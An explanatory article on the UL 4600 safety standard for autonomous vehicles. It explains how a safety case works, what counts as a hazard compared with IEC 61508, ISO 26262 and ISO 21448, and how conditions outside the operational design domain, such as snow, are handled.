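# What counts as a hazard under UL 4600, the safety standard for autonomous products

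## What UL 4600 is and how its safety case works

UL 4600 is an American safety standard for vehicles that drive themselves without human supervision. Its publisher is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a non-profit that now writes product safety standards under the name UL Standards & Engagement. A developer who follows UL 4600 produces a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Companies adopt the standard voluntarily. The United States has no mandatory federal rules specifically for autonomous vehicles, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Vehicles*.

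The older standard IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems across industry, and ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles. Both were developed to address what happens when such a system fails or misbehaves. But a driverless car can injure someone even when every part is working. It may misread a scene its designers never imagined, or stop safely but block a fire engine. A standard that counts only breakdowns as hazards doesn't require its users to look for these other dangers.

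### History and editions

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber prototype struck a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, the first recorded traffic death involving an autonomous vehicle. A month later, Mike Wagner, chief executive of the safety firm Edge Case Research, spoke at a UL event about the state of the industry. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* recounts that Deborah Prince, a standards manager at UL, began talking with him afterwards about writing the standard that became UL 4600. Philip Koopman, Edge Case Research's chief technology officer and a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, led the proposal that followed in 2019. Traditional safety practice could count on a human operator to step in when something went wrong, and UL lists the loss of that operator among the changes the standard is meant to address.

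A review draft of UL 4600 came out in October 2019 and a voting draft in December. The 31 members of the voting panel came from developers such as Argo AI, Aurora and Uber, and from Intel, Nissan, the insurer Liberty Mutual, the Center for Auto Safety, the US Department of Transportation and several universities. The panel worked through hundreds of comments, and UL published the first edition on 1 April 2020.

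The second edition followed on 15 March 2022. It revised the requirements on safety cases, hazards and risks, sensors and object tracking, and assessment, and reworded the terminology without intending to change its meaning. UL had also been preparing a separate standard for driverless trucks. It dropped that plan and merged the two panels because the members did not find trucks different enough from cars to need their own document, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Second Edition of UL 4600 Published*. The third edition, dated 17 March 2023 and 291 pages long, added trucks. It also added requirements on how a vehicle behaves after an incident and a more precise definition of one kind of safety performance indicator, a measurement that shows whether a claim in the safety case still holds once vehicles are in service.

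The third edition is still current. In June 2026 the American National Standards Institute's store listed UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) as the most recent version, and UL listed no new edition of UL 4600 in its own shop between February and October 2026. Work on the standard continues, with nearly 40 voting members.

Much of the public explanation of UL 4600 comes from Philip Koopman, who told a congressional subcommittee that he is the standard's primary author (Koopman, 2023, *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*). He has also written a guidebook to the standard and answers questions about it on his blog, Safe Autonomy. He is a very good source on how the standard is meant to work, but he has a stake in how well it is seen to work.

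### What a developer has to argue

UL 4600 is a goal-based standard, which means it specifies what a developer must show but not how to show it. "We're standardizing the safety case," Koopman told Mobility Engineering, as opposed to the product. For example, a prescriptive standard might require lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. UL 4600 instead requires the developer to argue credibly that the vehicle will detect and classify the objects that matter with whatever sensors it has, according to a UL (2023) news story on the third edition. The standard also sets no fixed number of test miles. The developer must argue that its mix of analysis, simulation, closed-course driving and road testing was robust enough, both for the first release and for each software update.

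Two terms define the scope of the argument. The *item* is everything that the safety case covers. UL (2023) chose the word over "system" or "product" in the third edition because a vehicle's safety may depend on infrastructure, services and support processes that people wouldn't normally consider part of the vehicle. A route planner running on a distant server belongs to the item if it helps control the car. The item may also include a whole platoon of trucks. The *operational design domain*, or ODD, is the set of specific conditions under which the system is designed to function, such as certain streets, speeds and kinds of weather.

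Inside those boundaries the safety case consists of claims, argument and evidence. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the vehicle yields to pedestrians at crossings". Evidence is the material that bears on it: test results, analyses, records from the road. The argument is the reasoning that connects them, and it usually proceeds by splitting a broad claim into narrower ones until each is small enough to check. One of the examples that UL gives in the scope clause, the opening part of the standard that fixes what it covers, concerns a vehicle whose ODD leaves out unpaved roads without lane markings. Laid out as claims, it looks like this:

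- Claim: the vehicle stays off unpaved roads that have no lane markings.
  - Sub-claim: the map identifies all unpaved roads in the service area, and a geofence (a boundary drawn in software) keeps the vehicle away from them.
  - Sub-claim: the developer quickly identifies roads that have lost their markings during repaving but still carry traffic.

The published example gives claims but no evidence for them. A survey comparing the map with the ground could support the claim about the map, and a log of the hours between the start of roadworks and the map's update could support the claim about repaving. Repaving is harder to deal with because it can make an accurate map wrong within a day. An assessor who found nothing about repaving would have good reason to call the safety case incomplete, because the case must still address conditions that the developer leaves out of the ODD.

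UL 4600 does not prescribe a design process. The scope of the first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), allows any reasonable method of listing hazards. But it requires some work products, including a hazard log, which records the hazards the team has found and how far it has dealt with each.

### Prompt elements

Most of the standard's length comes from lists. Each clause states a requirement, often a very short one. *Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2023) quotes clause 6.3.1 as "Potentially relevant hazards shall be identified." That gives little guidance on its own, so each requirement is followed by a list of prompt elements, which name matters the safety case must consider. Koopman calls them the "Did you think of that?" things. They range from lightning striking a moving vehicle to a black tyre tread lying on a freshly paved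 black road.

Each prompt is mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. Adding up the risks of the whole item, for example, is highly recommended.

According to Koopman, a developer must consider the prompts on this long list but only has to act on the ones that matter to its vehicle. Safe Autonomy's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* confirms that a team may leave aside topics that do not apply. For example, the builder of a delivery van with no seats could set aside a prompt about passengers getting out safely. Unlike starting from a blank page, working through the list makes the omission a deliberate decision that someone else can question.

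The lists of prompts cannot guarantee completeness. UL describes them as non-exhaustive and expects design teams to add their own entries. It also calls the requirements as a whole necessary but possibly not sufficient. A team that works through every prompt and then stops may still miss a hazard specific to its vehicle or city.

### Who checks the safety case

Conformance requires a self-assessment, in which the development team creates and vets its own safety case, followed by an independent assessment by people outside the team. Under the first edition, the independent assessor mainly audited whether the safety case was complete and traceable. Since the second edition in 2022, the assessor has also had to examine its technical substance, as Koopman explained in a post collected on the same page as Safe Autonomy's *The UL 4600 Guidebook* (2022).

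The independent assessor may work for the same company, at arm's length from the developers, although Koopman encourages firms to hire an outside body. The 2019 proposal treated external assessment as necessary, partly for transparency, but the published standard provides little transparency. The assessment report covers how far the developer has met the requirements but not what the safety case contains. There is no certificate, and the developer need not show the safety case to the public or to any third party. "The only people that know about it are the people in the room," Koopman said of the assessor's sign-off. When a company says it conforms to UL 4600, outsiders therefore learn that a safety argument exists and that an assessor accepted it, but they usually cannot judge whether the argument is good.

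### Safe, acceptable, risk and loss

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, set out the standard's core definitions side by side with those of the ISO standards. William Widen is a law professor at the University of Miami. In UL 4600 the terms run as follows:

| Term | Meaning in UL 4600 |
|---|---|
| Safe | Having an acceptable risk, after mitigation, at the level of the whole item, as the safety case defines it |
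| Acceptable | Sufficient to achieve the overall item risk that the safety case determines |
| Risk | The probability that a loss event occurs, combined with the severity of that loss |
| Loss | A substantive adverse outcome, from damage to property or the environment, through injury or death of animals, to injury or death of people |

UL 4600 deliberately defines *loss* broadly, so a robotaxi that demolishes a garden wall or kills a dog has caused a loss. ISO 26262 defines harm more narrowly, as physical injury or damage to persons.

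The phrase "at the level of the whole item" has consequences too. Common practice in the car industry, as Koopman and Widen describe it, is to take the hazards one at a time and make sure that no single one carries an unreasonable risk. UL 4600 turns attention to the total, which is why summing is among its highly recommended prompts. Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose a team has identified 200 separate hazards and has brought each down to one serious injury per 100 million hours of driving, a rate it considers tolerable. If the hazards are unrelated, the rates simply add:

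200 × (1 / 100,000,000) = 1 / 500,000

The vehicle as a whole then causes one serious injury every 500,000 hours. A large fleet would accumulate that many hours quickly, and a team that looked only at single hazards would miss this figure. The sum is only as accurate as the estimates behind it, and another prompt in the same group calls for a confidence level alongside the probability, covering the entire causal chain.

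*Safe* and *acceptable* are the weak terms because their definitions refer back to the safety case, which the developer writes. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that this gives the developer latitude to decide what "safe" means. They also warn that, with safety standards in general, companies that want to comply cheaply have a strong incentive to interpret definitions in their own favour. The assessor can object that a developer has set the bar too low, but UL 4600 gives no number to cite in support.

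### The nine topics in scope, and the meaning of "hazard"

The third edition's scope clause lists nine topics that UL explicitly places in scope. Shortened, they are:

- a) operation in environments that may have no structure, such as lanes or markings;
- b) sensor data that may be inaccurate, incomplete or misleading;
- c) the effects of flawed or biased data, including test data, field reports and the data used to train machine-learning components;
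- d) the effects of simulation models that may be imprecise or incomplete;
- e) defects and failures of hardware and software;
- f) human contributions to risk, by occupants, pedestrians, maintenance staff and others, including malicious physical acts;
- g) the whole lifecycle, from the collection of design data to retirement, along with changes in the surroundings over that time;
- h) the contribution that conformance with other standards makes to the safety case, in particular ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 (a companion standard on vehicles that fall short without any fault);
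- i) the freedom to mix kinds of argument, for instance by using different functional safety standards for different subsystems.

Entry e covers defects and failures, the traditional core of the subject, including those in communications, engineering tools and supporting infrastructure as well as in the vehicle. Entries h and i concern how a developer may build the safety case. The other entries name sources of risk, most of which can arise without a broken part.

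Entry a includes two examples. In one, a vehicle is the first to enter an open farm field being used as an overflow car park, with cows and hay bales in the field and nobody directing traffic. In the other, a crowd has spilled into the street at a fire. Hoses lie on the road, burning debris is falling, the traffic signals are out, and injured people at the exits are calling for driverless taxis to take them to hospital. In both cases, all the vehicle's components may be working properly. The developer need not make the vehicle provide full service in such scenes, but must still argue that the risk is acceptable. An example that Koopman and Widen give in another context illustrates entry c. If the training data contain too few people in yellow clothing, the vehicle may fail to recognise a construction worker in yellow as a person. That risk originates in a data set, perhaps years before the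 car reaches the street.

The number of entries doesn't show how much each one matters, though. Koopman's guidebook goes through the standard chapter by chapter, and several of those chapters (software engineering, dependability, tools, testing) cover topics any functional safety engineer would recognise. UL 4600 keeps traditional functional safety and adds a good deal to it.

UL 4600 opens with definitions, but the published commentaries that explain its vocabulary do not define "hazard". Koopman and Widen give the standard's meaning for five terms, including "safety case", but not for "hazard". Salem and colleagues quote the clause on identifying hazards without giving a definition. The meaning therefore has to be inferred from the neighbouring terms and the scope clause.

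ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for people who draft safety standards, defines a hazard generally as a "potential source of harm". ISO 26262 narrows this by adding that malfunctioning behaviour must be the cause, as *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) points out. UL 4600's definitions of risk and loss contain no such restriction, so a loss counts whatever its cause. If "hazard" were restricted to malfunctions, clause 6.3.1 would allow a developer to leave the fire scene out of its hazard log, even though the scope clause uses that scene as an example of what is in scope. The change list for UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022) also lists faults and hazards separately in its heading for section 6, "Faults, Hazards, Risks".

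In UL 4600, a hazard is most plausibly a potential source of loss, whether or not anything has malfunctioned. The glossary may define it more narrowly, because UL meant its terminology to be compatible with ISO 26262. But compatible definitions need not be identical, and ISO 21448 had already changed the ISO 26262 definition to suit its own subject.

### What the standard leaves open

UL 4600 has a broad scope, but its most important limit is that it covers fully autonomous operation and not whether a person can supervise a vehicle or take it over effectively. UL gives the example of a car that is never supposed to hand control to its occupant but does so anyway, with three seconds' warning. The standard covers the improper handover, but not whether three seconds is long enough or whether the occupant can drive. It also does not cover battery safety, seat belts, airbags or most of the detail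 of information security, although the developer must have a security plan. The standard, as The Robot Report quotes it, calls the safety case "just one of many important parts" of a complete framework for assuring safety.

UL 4600 defines no performance criteria or acceptable level of risk, according to UL's press release for the first edition (UL, 2020). It also sets no requirements for ethical decisions about releasing a product or for the ethics of the product's behaviour. Legal questions are out of scope, including who is liable after a crash and how much risk society should accept. Koopman told Mobility Engineering that "acceptably safe" means a loss rate that is acceptably low but not zero, and the standard leaves others to decide how low that rate must be.

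UL 4600 does not rank one kind of loss against another. Koopman and Widen imagine driving automation that halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. Many people would reject it despite the lower total. A developer with such a vehicle would have to take its own position on that trade-off in its safety case.

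## A press and a car: hazards under IEC 61508 and ISO 26262

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published IEC 61508, its general standard for electronic safety systems, in 1998, and the second edition, from 2010, is still in force. ISO 26262, which adapts it for cars, defines hazards by malfunction. IEC 61508 has a different restriction, which an ordinary factory press illustrates.

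### A press and its guard

A power press shapes metal by driving a ram down onto a die. Between strokes, operators reach under the ram to place or remove parts, so many presses have an interlocking guard, a movable barrier connected to the machine's controls. According to HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, the press cannot move until the guard is closed. The guard then either stays locked until the dangerous movement has stopped, or stops that movement when someone opens it.

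A manufacturer would look first for a standard specific to its machine. *Machine Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) lists hydraulic presses among the machines that have one, and describes IEC 62061 as the variant of IEC 61508 for machinery in general. But a manufacturer can also apply IEC 61508 itself, and the method is easiest to follow in that form.

The analysis starts with the *equipment under control*, the machine or plant that carries the hazards. Here it is the press's frame, ram, die and drive. A separate control system reads the operator's foot pedal and brings the ram down. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, stresses that the equipment under control excludes the safety systems, because engineers choose those only after studying the hazards. At this stage, they therefore analyse the press without a guard.

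The hazard analysis comes next. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* quotes clause 7.4.2.3, which requires the analyst to determine hazards "under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances", including foreseeable misuse and malevolent action as well as fault conditions. IEC 61508 defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm", so the descending ram is a hazard even when it responds correctly to the pedal. Harm includes damage to property and the environment as well as injury, which brings IEC 61508 closer than ISO 26262 to UL 4600's broad idea of loss.

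The engineers then estimate how severe and how likely the injury is. If the risk is too high, they first try to remove it by changing the design, perhaps with a feeder that keeps hands away from the die. They then add safety functions, such as the guard interlock, to address the remaining risk. IEC (2004), the commission's introductory guide to the standard, gives a complete safety requirement for a similar machine, a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When the cover lifts by 5 mm or more, the motor must lose power and a brake must stop the blade within one second. A requirement for the press would take the same form, with its own opening distance and stopping time.

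The guide also assigns the blade's interlock a safety integrity level (SIL), which fixes how reliably the function has to work. There are four levels, and Lundteigen gives their limits as follows:

| Level | Chance of failure each time the function is needed, if that is less than once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if the need is more frequent or continuous |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
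| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The blade's interlock has to reach SIL 2. An operator who opens a press guard on every cycle needs the interlock far more than once a year, so the right-hand column applies. At SIL 2 the switch, circuit and brake together must fail dangerously less than once in a million hours, or about 114 years of continuous running. The middle column suits something like an emergency shutdown in a chemical plant. If the plant needs the shutdown once a year and it fails 0.5% of the time, the danger gets through at a rate of

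1 per year × 0.005 = 1 per 200 years.

These figures describe random breakdowns well but mistakes in design, software or set-up badly, so each higher level also brings stricter requirements on hardware layout, software development and working procedures. *Failure of interlock checks causes crushed hand* (2014), a blog post about a British case, shows why procedures matter. RSM Industries had new guards on a 160-tonne power press, but nobody had adjusted the interlock correctly, and the firm's daily checks missed the error 12 times. In May 2013 an agency worker reached in for finished parts, hit the foot pedal by accident and had his hand crushed. The press responded to the pedal as normal, but the protection failed because it was set wrongly, not because a part had worn out.

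### What IEC 61508 narrows

The restriction comes from the term *functional safety*, which IEC informally defines as the part of overall safety that depends on a system "operating correctly in response to its inputs". The guide's example is an electric motor that may overheat. A sensor that cuts the power in time counts as functional safety, but thicker insulation that withstands the heat does not, although it may protect against the same hazard.

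The press offers similar pairs. WorkSafe Victoria's *Controlling risks from power press machines* recommends covers over foot pedals and chocks that stop the ram from falling during maintenance. A pedal cover might have saved the worker's hand at RSM, but it has no electronics and responds to no input. IEC 61508 requires the analyst to identify the falling ram as a hazard whatever the remedy, but its detailed requirements apply to the electronic protection and not to the chocks.

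The boundary isn't perfectly sharp. Lundteigen finds the official definitions difficult to apply, so in her teaching she replaces them with one centred on active safety systems that respond to hazardous situations. She adds that a control function that runs all the time also falls within functional safety if safety depends on it, as in railway signalling. A driverless car depends on its driving software in much the same way.

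A standard can also require companies to identify more hazards than it requires them to address. IEC 61508 lists malevolent action in clause 7.4.2.3 and recommends a threat analysis where an attack is foreseeable. Yet *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* finds no requirement in IEC 61508 for specific measures to make an attack harder.

### A car's brakes under ISO 26262

ISO 26262 appeared in 2011, and its current edition dates from 2018. Its definition of a hazard depends on malfunctioning behaviour, which means failure or unintended behaviour of an item with respect to its design intent. Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, explains that an item is a vehicle-level function, such as braking, that uses at least one sensor, one controller and one actuator.

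In a brake-by-wire car, the pedal sends an electrical signal and a computer applies the brakes. Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, imagine a fault that limits such a car to a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared on dry asphalt. Stopping distance is d = v² / 2a, where v is the speed and a the deceleration. If a healthy car can decelerate at 8 metres per second squared, it stops from 80 km/h in about 31 metres, while the faulty car needs about 62. Where the healthy car stops, the faulty one is still moving at about 57 km/h.

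The team now combines the malfunction with situations in which it could hurt someone, such as a pedestrian crossing ahead. Each combination is a *hazardous event*, and the team rates it on three scales:

- severity, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries);
- exposure, meaning how often the car is in that situation, from E0 (almost never) to E4 (very frequently);
- controllability, meaning how well an average driver could still avoid the harm, from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

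Schildbach explains that the sum of the three numbers gives the automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest, and 9, 8 and 7 give C, B and A. A lower sum, or a zero on any scale, means that ordinary quality management is enough. For the weak brakes, a team might choose S3 because the pedestrian could die, E3 because drivers meet pedestrians fairly often, and C2 because many drivers could still steer round the person:

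3 + 3 + 2 = 8, which is ASIL B.

These ratings are illustrative. The team derives a safety goal from the hazardous event, in this case to prevent the loss of braking power or to warn the driver early. The hardware and software used to meet the goal inherit its level. Schildbach gives a target of 100 random hardware failures per billion hours for ASIL B and 10 for ASIL D.

Every hazard in this procedure starts from a malfunction. If the driver presses the pedal too late and the brakes deliver full force, the pedestrian is hurt just as badly as if the brakes had failed, but this is not a hazard under ISO 26262. That limit is sensible for a braking system, because its maker cannot be responsible for the driver's attention.

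### Rating controllability with no driver

Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that the controllability scale cannot apply directly to a driverless car, because it measures the chance that a human driver will react in time. Warg and colleagues describe controllability slightly more broadly, as what the "persons involved" can do. On that reading, a pedestrian's ability to jump clear still counts towards controllability, though a developer could hardly rely on it.

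Schildbach expects the rating to go to C3 for automated vehicles in general. The braking example then scores 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 and moves from ASIL B to ASIL C. This is cautious, but the rating no longer separates failures the vehicle can handle from those it cannot. One car may have a second braking circuit and software that pulls over when the first circuit weakens, while another has neither, yet both receive C3 because nobody is at the wheel.

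An automated vehicle also can't always deal with a fault by switching the system off. If lane-keeping assistance detects a fault and shuts down, the driver keeps steering. Schildbach points out that ISO 26262 was designed mainly for functions like this, whereas an automated vehicle has to keep operating after a fault.

Exposure also becomes uncertain. For a car with a driver, the team can look up how often people brake hard, but Warg and colleagues point out that a driverless car's own decisions affect how often it brakes hard. If its software treats braking above 3 metres per second squared as uncomfortable and keeps its distance accordingly, the car will rarely need more than the 4 metres per second squared that the faulty brakes can deliver. An analyst who assumes that hard braking is rare is then relying on the software whose safety is in question.

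Shinde and colleagues, half of whom work for the driverless-truck company Torc Robotics, propose splitting controllability into two parts. *Transferability* is the vehicle's ability to hand over to a fallback system and reach a safe state before the fault causes harm. They grade it from T0, a seamless transfer, to T3, no workable fallback, and compare the grade claimed for the design with the grade that tests support in a particular place. For example, a developer might claim T1 for a truck because it can pull onto the hard shoulder, but the truck might achieve only T2 where the shoulder is blocked. The developer would then have to qualify the claim, test further or keep the truck off such roads. *Predictability* is how well other road users can anticipate what the vehicle will do. Transferability is the more convincing substitute for a driver's control, since a cyclist who foresees a collision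 may still have no room to avoid it. The thresholds between the transferability grades still need calibration.

Warg and colleagues would go further and stop deriving safety goals from lists of hazards and situations. Instead, the developer first sets a budget for each class of consequence, such as a maximum number of deaths or severe injuries per hour. The developer then sorts all possible incidents into types, whose combined contribution to each class must stay below its budget. Incidents that hurt nobody, such as forcing another driver into an emergency manoeuvre, can also have a budget. This avoids the circular estimate of exposure, but somebody still has to decide how many deaths to allow, which the proposal leaves open.

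### What ISO 21448 adds

Weak brakes are a malfunction, but a car can also endanger people without any fault. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers such cases under the name *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF). It uses ISO 26262's definition of a hazard but replaces "malfunctioning" with "hazardous" and "of the item" with "at the vehicle level". A hazard is then a potential source of harm caused by the vehicle's hazardous behaviour, whether or not anything has broken.

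A *functional insufficiency* causes that behaviour, and there are two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in what the developers wrote down, such as a missing requirement for an unusual road sign. A performance insufficiency is a limit of the technology, such as a sensor's range. Either can have no effect until a *triggering condition*, a specific feature of the situation, activates it. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. The system's poor classification is the insufficiency, and the circumstances that made the sign look like a vehicle are the triggering condition.

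Developers look for such pairs, change the design or restrict its use, and then evaluate the remaining risk. They have to do this for both known and unknown hazardous scenarios, and the unknown ones are much harder. ISO allows an acceptance criterion such as one accident per so many kilometres, which the developer can take from traffic statistics. If the figure is one per 10 million kilometres, then by a standard statistical rule a fleet would have to drive about 30 million kilometres without an accident to support that claim with 95% confidence. Schildbach doubts that such brute-force testing can work, partly because the developer, strictly speaking, isn't allowed to change the system during the test.

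ISO 21448 keeps ISO 26262's definitions of risk and harm, so only injury to people counts as harm. It leaves electronic faults to ISO 26262. It covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep while a driver-assistance system steers, but not cyberattacks or deliberate abuse.

### One missed road worker under four standards

Suppose a driverless car approaches roadworks in daylight, with every camera, computer and brake working to specification. A worker in yellow clothing steps into the lane. The training data contained few people dressed like this, so the perception software mistakes the worker for roadside equipment. The car keeps its speed and hits the worker. This hypothetical is modeled on Koopman and Widen's example of yellow clothing.

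A carmaker wouldn't use IEC 61508, but its logic can be applied to this case. The car is the equipment under control, and a moving car with a person in its path is a hazard whatever the cause. The analysis would then examine the function that should have prevented the collision, such as automatic braking for people. That function did not prevent it, and IEC's guide lists incorrect specifications among the sources of dangerous failure. So IEC 61508 can cover the event if the specification of the braking function had a gap. It is less helpful if the specification was right and the trained software didn't meet it.

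Under ISO 26262, whether a car that misses a pedestrian has malfunctioned depends on the design intent. If the car was meant to run its perception software as trained, nothing malfunctioned, but if it was meant to stop for people, failing to stop was unintended behaviour. The Cruise accident of October 2023 raises this question in practice. ISO 21448 supports the first reading, because its introduction describes the ISO 26262 series as based on the assumption that the intended functionality is safe. Even on that reading, the team would have to consider a missed pedestrian as a possible result of a fault, such as a dead camera or a corrupted memory chip.

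ISO 21448 fits the event most closely. The weak recognition of yellow clothing is a performance insufficiency, and the worker's appearance at that spot is the triggering condition. If the developers' requirements for training data omitted work clothing, that omission is also an insufficiency of specification. The standard also distinguishes an insufficiency that is dangerous alone from one that is dangerous only in combination with another. For example, if a lidar had detected a solid object in the lane, the camera's error would have caused harm only because another part of the software discounted the lidar data.

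The event falls within the scope of UL 4600 whether or not it was a malfunction, because the scope clause mentions biased training data and the worker's injury is a loss.

| Standard | What it calls the event | Who must analyse it | What they must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 (by analogy) | A hazard, the moving car, with a safety function that did not prevent the harm | Whoever specifies or develops the equipment and its protection | The safety function meets its requirements at the assigned SIL |
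| ISO 26262 | No hazard on the narrower reading; malfunctioning behaviour if the design intent was to stop for people | The developer of the item, at least for faults with the same result | No unreasonable risk from malfunctions, with each safety goal met at its ASIL |
| ISO 21448 | Hazardous behaviour from a functional insufficiency that a triggering condition activated | The developers of the driving function, including suppliers who share the work | The remaining risk from known and unknown scenarios meets the acceptance criterion |
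| UL 4600 | A loss, with biased training data as a source of risk | The developer, whose safety case an independent assessor then examines | The risk of the whole item is acceptable, with flaws in the data taken into account |

A carmaker that applied both ISO standards properly would therefore have looked for the hazard of a missed worker. The example counts against using ISO 26262 alone, but it doesn't show that a developer needs UL 4600 to find this kind of hazard.

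### The case for dividing hazards among standards

A narrow scope lets engineers finish the analysis. They can list the ways a brake or a press guard may fail and check the list for gaps. Warg and colleagues, who criticise ISO 26262's method for driverless cars, accept that the relevant situations are bounded for an ordinary function used by a human driver, because the driver expects only a limited service from it. For an automated driving system, they call the number of situations "virtually infinite" unless its operating conditions are very restricted. A narrow scope also allows numerical measures such as ASIL B's 100 failures per billion hours, which an engineer can calculate from component data and an assessor can dispute, whereas UL 4600 sets no level of acceptable risk.

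Responsibility is also easier to assign when something goes wrong, because different parties handle different parts of a safety system's life. IEC 61508 divides that life into 16 phases, from the first concept to decommissioning. According to Lundteigen, manufacturers concentrate on designing and certifying components, while the owner of a plant is most directly involved in operation and later changes. The maker of an interlock switch can therefore sell a certified product to many industries without analysing each customer's press. At RSM, the firm was responsible for the daily checks, and it paid £19,300 in fines and costs.

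Different causes also need different remedies. A second computer protects a car if the first one fails. But if both run the same trained software, both will miss the worker in yellow, so the second computer doesn't reduce that hazard. More data or a different kind of sensor is needed instead. ISO makes a similar point in ISO 21448. It accepts that functional insufficiencies could be regarded as systematic faults, but says the measures against them are specific to ISO 21448.

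The divided system also accounts for what each standard leaves out. A table in ISO 21448 assigns the causes of hazardous events to different standards: electronic faults to ISO 26262, weaknesses of AI algorithms to ISO 21448 itself, attacks on a vehicle's security to ISO/SAE 21434, and eye damage from a lidar beam to the laser standard IEC 60825. A laser physicist and a software tester can each work from a document written for their field. This is a strong argument for dividing the work, and machinery safety already operates in much the same way, with several hundred European standards ranging from general principles to individual types of machine.

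### Where gaps can open

This arrangement can miss hazards that cross the boundaries between its parts. For example, an ageing camera may produce slightly noisy images, causing the software to miss a worker in yellow. The software would have barely recognised that worker with a new camera, and would have recognised a worker in blue even with the old one. The team responsible for faults may judge the noise harmless because the software copes with it in ordinary scenes, while the team responsible for insufficiencies tests yellow clothing only with new cameras. Both teams' results are correct, but the combination of noise and yellow clothing kills the worker. ISO 21448 allows the description of a scene to include failed parts, so a careful developer could test the two together. But faults are outside that standard's scope, and each team can easily leave the combination to the other.

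ISO's table does not seem to cover some events. Suppose a man stands in front of a robotaxi to trap the passenger so that an accomplice can attack her. All the car's parts work, and nobody has broken into its software. ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse by other road users, but its definition of misuse excludes any use of the system intended to cause harm. The table lists ISO/SAE 21434 only for attacks that exploit security vulnerabilities, and stopping for pedestrians is not obviously one. UL 4600 explicitly includes malicious physical acts in its scope.

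Other gaps arise because ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 share a definition of harm that excludes damage to property, such as a garden wall. IEC 61508, the parent of ISO 26262, does count property damage as harm. Adding ISO 21448 to ISO 26262 therefore covers more causes of harm without adding new types of harm.

ISO 26262 also has no explicit requirement to combine the risks from unrelated hazards, as Koopman and Widen point out. The same problem arises between standards when a company uses several. Separate teams may show that the risks from faults, insufficiencies and attacks are each reasonable without anyone checking whether the total is, though a good company will make sure that somebody does.

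The boundaries also change when the standards are revised. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* forecasts a third edition of IEC 61508 in early 2027, and voting on IEC's new text of Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026. The training company Omnex (2026) expects the third edition of ISO 26262 in the second quarter of 2028. ISO 21448 takes its basic vocabulary from the latest edition of ISO 26262, so a new definition of harm in ISO 26262 would change what ISO 21448 covers even if its own text stayed the same.

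The narrower standards are still a reasonable choice for the parts they were written for. A developer can cite conformance with them in a UL 4600 safety case, but must also argue in it that the trapped passenger and the ageing camera pose an acceptable risk.

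## Unexpected snow: what UL 4600 asks about conditions a vehicle is not built for

Suppose a robotaxi company in a city with little snow leaves snow out of its vehicles' ODD, the set of conditions under which they are designed to function. UL 4600 allows this, and according to its scope clause, developers are expected to deal with many difficult prompts in the same way. But for every exclusion, the developer must argue that the exclusion does not itself cause unacceptable risk.

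In UL's example, a vehicle not built for snow may set out under a clear forecast and meet snow halfway through its trip, so the safety case still includes snow. The developer argues that the vehicle can end the trip by stopping in its lane despite the snow. The developer also argues, with evidence, that snow is rare enough in that location for the added risk of these stops to be acceptable.

### Why the duty exists

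Safety engineers have traditionally relied on human operators to keep a system within its limits. A pilot, for example, is supposed to avoid flying in extreme weather. Koopman and Widen argue that because a driverless car has no such person on board, enforcing the ODD must count as part of safety. The vehicle may have to refuse to start a trip, and it needs an acceptably safe response when conditions change on short notice. In *Practical guidance*, written for the University of York's programme on assuring autonomy, Hawkins likewise holds that a road vehicle's safety must be assured under all conditions, even if it can drive itself only under some.

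Other standards also address this situation. ISO 34503, which covers how to specify an ODD, calls for a *minimal risk manoeuvre* or a handover to a waiting user when a vehicle reaches the border of its ODD, according to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026). The manoeuvre brings the vehicle to a stop to reduce the risk of a crash. ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 address such manoeuvres too, but Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, find that they cover the situation only until the vehicle stops. UL 4600's snow example also covers the risk that the stationary car creates.

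### Detecting the snow and stopping

The vehicle first has to recognise that it is snowing. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2025), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, work through an argument of this kind for automated trucks that run between freight hubs, with heavy snowfall outside the ODD. Their main claim is that a truck causes no unreasonable risk when it leaves its ODD. They support it with three narrower claims:

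- The system correctly determines the relevant conditions, such as the type of road and the amount of snowfall.
- It recognises when those conditions put the truck outside its ODD.
- That recognition actually triggers a minimal risk manoeuvre.

The starting template lacked the third claim, so a developer who used it unchanged could have shown that the truck detects snow perfectly without showing that it then stops.

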